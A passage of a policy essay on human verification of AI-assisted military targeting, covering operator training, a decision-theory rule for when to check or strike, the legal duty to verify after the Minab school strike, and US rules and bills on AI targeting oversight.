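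Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, with new tests when changes to the system require them. The Boeing 737 Max shows why such changes matter. Boeing added software that could act on the plane's controls to prevent a stall, but did not explain it well to pilots. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. American investigators found that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis. Before switching on an update, a military unit could give operators a short test on what has changed, including one example of a new kind of error.

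Training under a countdown may also teach people to hurry. In the first experiment of *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, participants who had worked under time pressure stayed fast after it ended. Trainers could therefore teach the full check without a deadline and add time pressure only once operators do the check reliably.

Operators also lose skills they stop using. After the Air France crash, some analysts worried that automation had left pilots with too little practice for when they had to take over. A unit could spend an hour a week identifying vehicles without AI, which would also supply the unaided scores that a reliance drill needs for comparison.

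## Deciding when to stop checking and act

Even with clear screens and well-trained reviewers, a commander must at some point stop checking and decide whether to act. A simple rule from decision theory is to weigh the harm of acting on a false assessment against the benefit of acting on a true one. The laws of war limit how far a commander may follow that rule, and armed forces and their critics disagree about how much checking the law requires in a fast campaign.

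### When acting pays

Suppose that acting on a true assessment gains *B*, acting on a false one costs *C*, and doing nothing counts as zero. If *p* is the probability that the assessment is true, acting is worth on average:

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is above zero only when:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold for striking is a 90 per cent chance that the assessment is true. If sheltering from a real missile does nine times as much good as sheltering from a false alarm does harm, the threshold for taking shelter is 10 per cent. An assessment with a 50 per cent chance of being true therefore more than justifies taking shelter but falls far short of justifying a strike.

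Nobody can measure *B* and *C* exactly, but the rule depends only on their ratio. A commander can estimate it by asking how many missed launchers would be as bad as one mistaken strike. If the answer is nine, the threshold is 90 per cent.

### When another check pays

Checking prevents some mistakes but takes time, and the chance to act may pass. Let *t* be the share of true assessments that a check confirms, *f* the share of false ones that it confirms, and *L* the chance that the answer comes too late. If the commander acts only on a confirmation, checking first is worth:

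(1 − *L*) × (*ptB* − (1 − *p*)*fC*)

In the two cases below, the available check confirms 80 per cent of true assessments and 10 per cent of false ones, and has a 20 per cent chance of coming too late. In the first, an image model and a radio receiver both indicate a missile launcher, so the assessment has a 75 per cent chance of being true, as in the earlier example. A ground observer could check again before a strike. In the second, a system reports an incoming missile, and the alert has a 27 per cent chance of being true, like the unconfirmed launcher alert. Troops could take shelter at once or wait for a second sensor.

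| | Strike on the launcher | Shelter from the missile |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the assessment is true | 75 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Gain if true, cost if false | 1 and 9 | 9 and 1 |
| Threshold for acting | 90 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Value of acting now | −1.5 | 1.7 |
| Value of checking first | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Value of doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

Striking now is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5, while checking first is worth 0.8 × (0.75 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.1 × 9) = 0.3. The commander should therefore check before striking. The troops should take shelter immediately, even though their alert is probably false.

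These gains and losses are illustrative, but checking before the strike remains the best choice as long as a mistaken strike is between about 1.2 and 24 times as bad as a correct one is good. The shelter decision is closer, and the troops would do better to wait for the second sensor if the chance of a late answer fell below about 9 per cent.

A check is worth the time only if one of its possible results would change the decision. A confirmation has to triple the odds to raise confidence in the launcher from 75 per cent to the 90 per cent needed to fire. A confirmation from the receiver that decoys could fool multiplied the odds by only 1.8. A check that weak would raise confidence only to 84 per cent, so the commander would hold fire whatever the result.

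A good check can also fail if staff treat every answer as confirmation. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Crootof (2026) attributes two mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan, in 2015 and 2021, partly to operators who took ambiguous information as proof that they had the right target. A written rule for what to do after each possible answer, as in the confirmation call, helps prevent this.

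If the observer confirms the launcher, its probability rises to 96 per cent, and striking now is worth 0.60. Another check of the same quality, with the same 20 per cent risk of delay, is worth 0.59, so on these figures the commander should stop checking. For a building, which can't move, the risk of delay may be close to zero. Another check is then worth 0.73, so the commander should check again.

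A serious weakness of the rule is that it lets a large enough gain outweigh civilian deaths. If planners raised the value of the launcher from 1 to 10, striking at 75 per cent without the observer would be worth 5.3 and checking first only 4.6. The law does not allow a commander to skip a feasible check just because skipping it has the higher calculated value.

### Rules to set before an operation

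Commanders can do this arithmetic in advance and give their staff a short table. A crew with two minutes then only has to find the right row. The thresholds below are examples:

| Action | Threshold | Checks before acting | If the checks give no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a drone to look | 2 per cent | None | Send it |
| Take shelter | 10 per cent | None, but check from the shelter | Stay there for a fixed time |
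| Strike a vehicle in open country | 90 per cent | Original observation and one independent source | Hold fire and keep following it |
| Strike a building in a town | 99 per cent | The same, plus a current image and a second reviewer working blind | Hold fire |

An assessment needs more checking when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. Striking a building with a missile, for example, needs more checking than launching a drone that can still be turned back.

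The last column also follows from the rule. If no answer comes, the commander must again choose between acting now and doing nothing. Under the rule, the commander holds fire at 75 per cent and takes shelter in the case of the missile alert.

Even if every target meets the threshold for certainty, a long list can contain many errors. If each of 1,000 targets is 99 per cent certain, about ten are wrong. A commander could therefore also cap the expected number of errors on the whole list, which staff can find by adding up the probability that each target is wrong. These probabilities have to take account of the base rate.

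Staff can often make waiting safer. A drone that follows the suspected launcher might cut the chance of losing it from 20 to 5 per cent, which raises the value of checking first from 0.30 to 0.36. An aircraft can fly towards a target while the observer looks again, provided the crew can still turn back. But an enemy may misread even a reversible step, such as the bomber crews' engine starts in 1980.

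These methods work only if people can check assessments as fast as they arrive. If software delivers 30 targets an hour and the reviewers can check 12, the backlog grows by 18 an hour and reaches 144 by the end of an eight-hour shift. Someone then has to add reviewers, delay some strikes or let targets through unchecked. A unit can give an officer the authority to slow the delivery of targets and set a trigger for doing so, such as the average review time falling below the time a proper check takes. Superiors should not judge that officer by the number of targets struck.

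Official guidance for units seems limited. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, has published five draft procedures for units to adapt because formal doctrine does not yet include such procedures.

### The legal duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are not civilians or civilian objects. The United States has not joined the treaty. But *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, describes the duty as customary international law too, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty. American targeting doctrine also requires officers to use current data and review all available intelligence instead of simply accepting an old database label.

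"Feasible" means practicable or possible in the circumstances of the attack. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), by the legal researcher Natali Gbele, takes this definition from the Red Cross commentary on the treaty. Which checks are feasible depends on the information, time and technical means available, so no fixed list exists. Commanders who rely on intelligence services must still assess how reliable the information is. Gbele also cites a report for the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, according to which commanders should set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating target information.

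Gbele argues that when a force uses AI to find targets, the duty to verify extends to the system's reliability. If she is right, human approval does not satisfy the law when it rests only on the output of a poorly tested system. A commander can't assess a system's test record during a two-minute alert, so most of this duty would fall on the people who test and approve the system beforehand.

The treaty also requires officers to presume that an object normally used by civilians, such as a school, serves no military purpose if they are unsure. The rule sets no numerical threshold for doubt. Under the American approach, the test is whether the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Under this test, whether their belief was reasonable would depend partly on whether anyone had tested whether Maven could do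 so.

### Time pressure that a force creates itself

A ship's crew with 90 seconds before impact can't check an assessment as thoroughly as a planner with a month, and the law does not require it to. The harder case is a force that is short of time because it chose to attack 1,000 targets in one day.

On a narrow reading, lawyers should judge what was feasible by the minutes and staff the officers actually had. The argument for this reading is that a commander has to decide how fast to fight, and a slow opening gives the enemy time to move launchers and fire them. If courts treated every fast campaign as a choice to check less, they would be ruling on strategy with hindsight.

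On a broader reading, the duty also covers the choice of tempo. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and Just Security notes that this duty applies throughout planning and execution, not just at the moment of approval. The narrow reading would let a force escape the duty by scheduling more strikes than its reviewers could examine. The broader reading seems stronger for fixed targets, because analysts can check a building before the war starts without giving up surprise. It is weaker for a launcher that appears on the second day.

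The disagreement may matter less at Minab than it first appears, because the school was a fixed building, its conversion was visible in public satellite images, and the United States chose the date of the attack. Gbele points out that journalists identified the school from open sources, which makes it hard to argue that military staff could not have done so. Just Security reaches a similar conclusion about the failure to use current data.

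On the earlier estimate, a team of 20 could have renewed 3,000 records in about six working days, well within the weeks of planning. This weakens the best counter-argument, that a check can be feasible for one target but not for thousands. With less time, analysts could have started with buildings in towns, where an error would kill the most civilians.

The decision rule also favours checking. If 2 per cent of old fixed targets have become civilian sites, striking one unchecked does more good than harm on average only if a mistaken strike is less than 49 times as bad as a correct one is good. Few people would accept that ratio when the correct strike hits a naval building and the mistaken one hits a school with about 260 pupils.

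Just Security raises a separate problem about the attack itself, in which three missiles hit the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second struck. Investigators would have to establish whether anyone could have seen the effects of the first missile in time to stop the others. If so, the duty of constant care also applied between the impacts.

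A breach of the duty to verify is not automatically a war crime, because under the statute of the International Criminal Court prosecutors would have to show intent, which an honest targeting error lacks. According to Just Security, commanders are also unlikely to be liable for their subordinates' acts unless someone specifically warned them about the building. The warnings CNN reported in July were about old data on Iranian targets in general. Dereliction of duty under American military law is, in Just Security's view, a more realistic charge, because negligently failing to do a known duty can be enough.

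### The case for speed and its critics

Military leaders want faster assessments because a late decision can also kill people. A launcher that escapes may fire at a city or an air base an hour later. In May, the Pentagon's AI chief told the House Armed Services Committee that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours (Stanley, 2026). General Michael Kurilla, who led the command before Admiral Cooper, said the command had built a system that could attack over a thousand targets every 24 hours, according to ABC17 News.

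Faster processing can also let staff use evidence they would otherwise ignore. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information unprocessed because they had too few analysts. Some of that information could have shown that a target was a civilian. Software that reads all of it may therefore prevent errors that analysts would make without it.

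Some officers doubt that older safeguards would work in a larger war. The retired Air Force general David Deptula argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents is unlikely to suit a war with China, because of the war's pace and scale. In such a war, holding fire for 20 minutes could mean losing a ship. Defense Secretary Hegseth made a related argument to the Senate, naming targeting cycles among the areas where the United States has to stay ahead, as Lee (2026) reports in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*.

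Crootof, who blames the Pentagon's decision process more than the software, replies that care and effectiveness often go together. Research she cites, covering more than 2,000 incidents, found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Each of those attacks used weapons and crews that could have been used against a real target. As special operations missions harmed fewer civilians, more of the missions succeeded. This counts against the idea that protecting civilians always reduces military success, but it doesn't prove that slowing down wins battles, because better intelligence may have produced both trends.

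Critics also worry about how moving planning into software affects human judgement. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says a conventional staff has built-in checks because its many planners have different expertise, whereas nobody can easily see how an AI system reached its answer. In the same article, retired general Bill Bender supports congressional oversight but warns that needless limits would mean missed opportunities, and that officials may be slow to loosen them as the technology improves.

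The case for speed is strongest for missiles in flight and launchers about to move, where delay is risky. There is much less reason to hurry the review of a building that has stood in the same place for years. People who favor speed and people who favor more checking could both accept a rule that the time AI saves on urgent targets be used to check fixed ones, although an army that measures success by targets struck has little incentive to adopt it.

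### What the current rules cover

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover Maven's target lists. A line-by-line commentary by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, lists the other exclusions, including unarmed platforms. A surveillance drone that flags targets with AI could therefore fall outside the directive, even though the armed drone that attacks those targets is covered.

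The directive does not define "appropriate". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, objects that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and called for a review every year after that. The memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, but also to test systems rigorously and keep commanders accountable. It does not specify how much time a person should have to check a target. No public version of the new directive seems to have appeared by early December.

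The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support as well as weapons. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024. Those states say they will test systems throughout their service lives and train users to understand the systems' limits and avoid automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no error rates or review times. Britain's JSP 936 directive uses another standard, "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, so allied officers working on the same target list may have to follow differently worded rules.

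### The September 2026 hearing and the bills in Congress

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing is a better guide to the criticism than to the military's response.

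The bill that deals most directly with checking, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), dates from July. For five years, it would require a commander or operator using an AI-enabled system to verify any target with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Its sponsors are Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

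This wording might not have saved the school in Minab. The official target record was wrong, but it was not exclusively AI-generated, because people had entered it into a database. A stronger rule would also require the second source to be recent and independent of the first.

The bill exempts missile defence. The calculation in the shelter example supports that exemption for some uses of those weapons, but not all. The exemption would probably cover Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The bill also requires the Pentagon to report how often its rules prevented or delayed the use of force, but not how many mistakes they prevented. A separate amendment proposed in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would provide some of this missing information by requiring a report on the false positives and false negatives of AI tools.

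Several other proposals would affect how people check AI assessments. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them as they stood in July:

| Proposal | Main addition to checking |
|---|---|
| Senate defence bill | Two risk tiers with matching levels of human judgement, training in overriding AI, and a record of failures |
| House defence bill | A revised directive that also covers decision support |
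| Senator Gillibrand's bill | Extra human review of uncertain or unusual outputs |
| Senator Schiff's bill | Tests with realistic numbers of civilians present |
| Senator Slotkin's bill | No waiver for an autonomous weapon that errs more often than trained people |
| Senator Kelly's bill | Preserved records of targeting decisions |

The House defence bill would change the directive's scope the most, extending the rules to AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force, which describes Maven well. The Senate version is more detailed about human control and testing. But the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to run many of the tests, faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

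Congress usually votes on a compromise between the two defence bills in December or January, and that compromise could still omit any of these provisions. No new bill on checking AI targets seems to have followed the September hearing. On 2 November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still suggesting what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and its safeguards for civilians.

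The bills in Just Security's comparison do not limit the pace of AI-assisted strikes or set a minimum review time. A coalition letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation asks that operators have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". The group's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum decision time for lethal attacks by autonomous weapons.

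A fixed one-minute window for checking would be simple to enforce, but a minute is too long for a crew facing a sea-skimming missile and too short to trace the intelligence on a building to its sources. An officer could also wait out the minute without checking anything. For planned strikes, a limit on the number of targets per reviewer might work better. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, each reviewer could approve three targets an hour. A force that wanted to strike 1,000 targets a day would then need 14 reviewers on duty around the clock, or about 42 people in three shifts.
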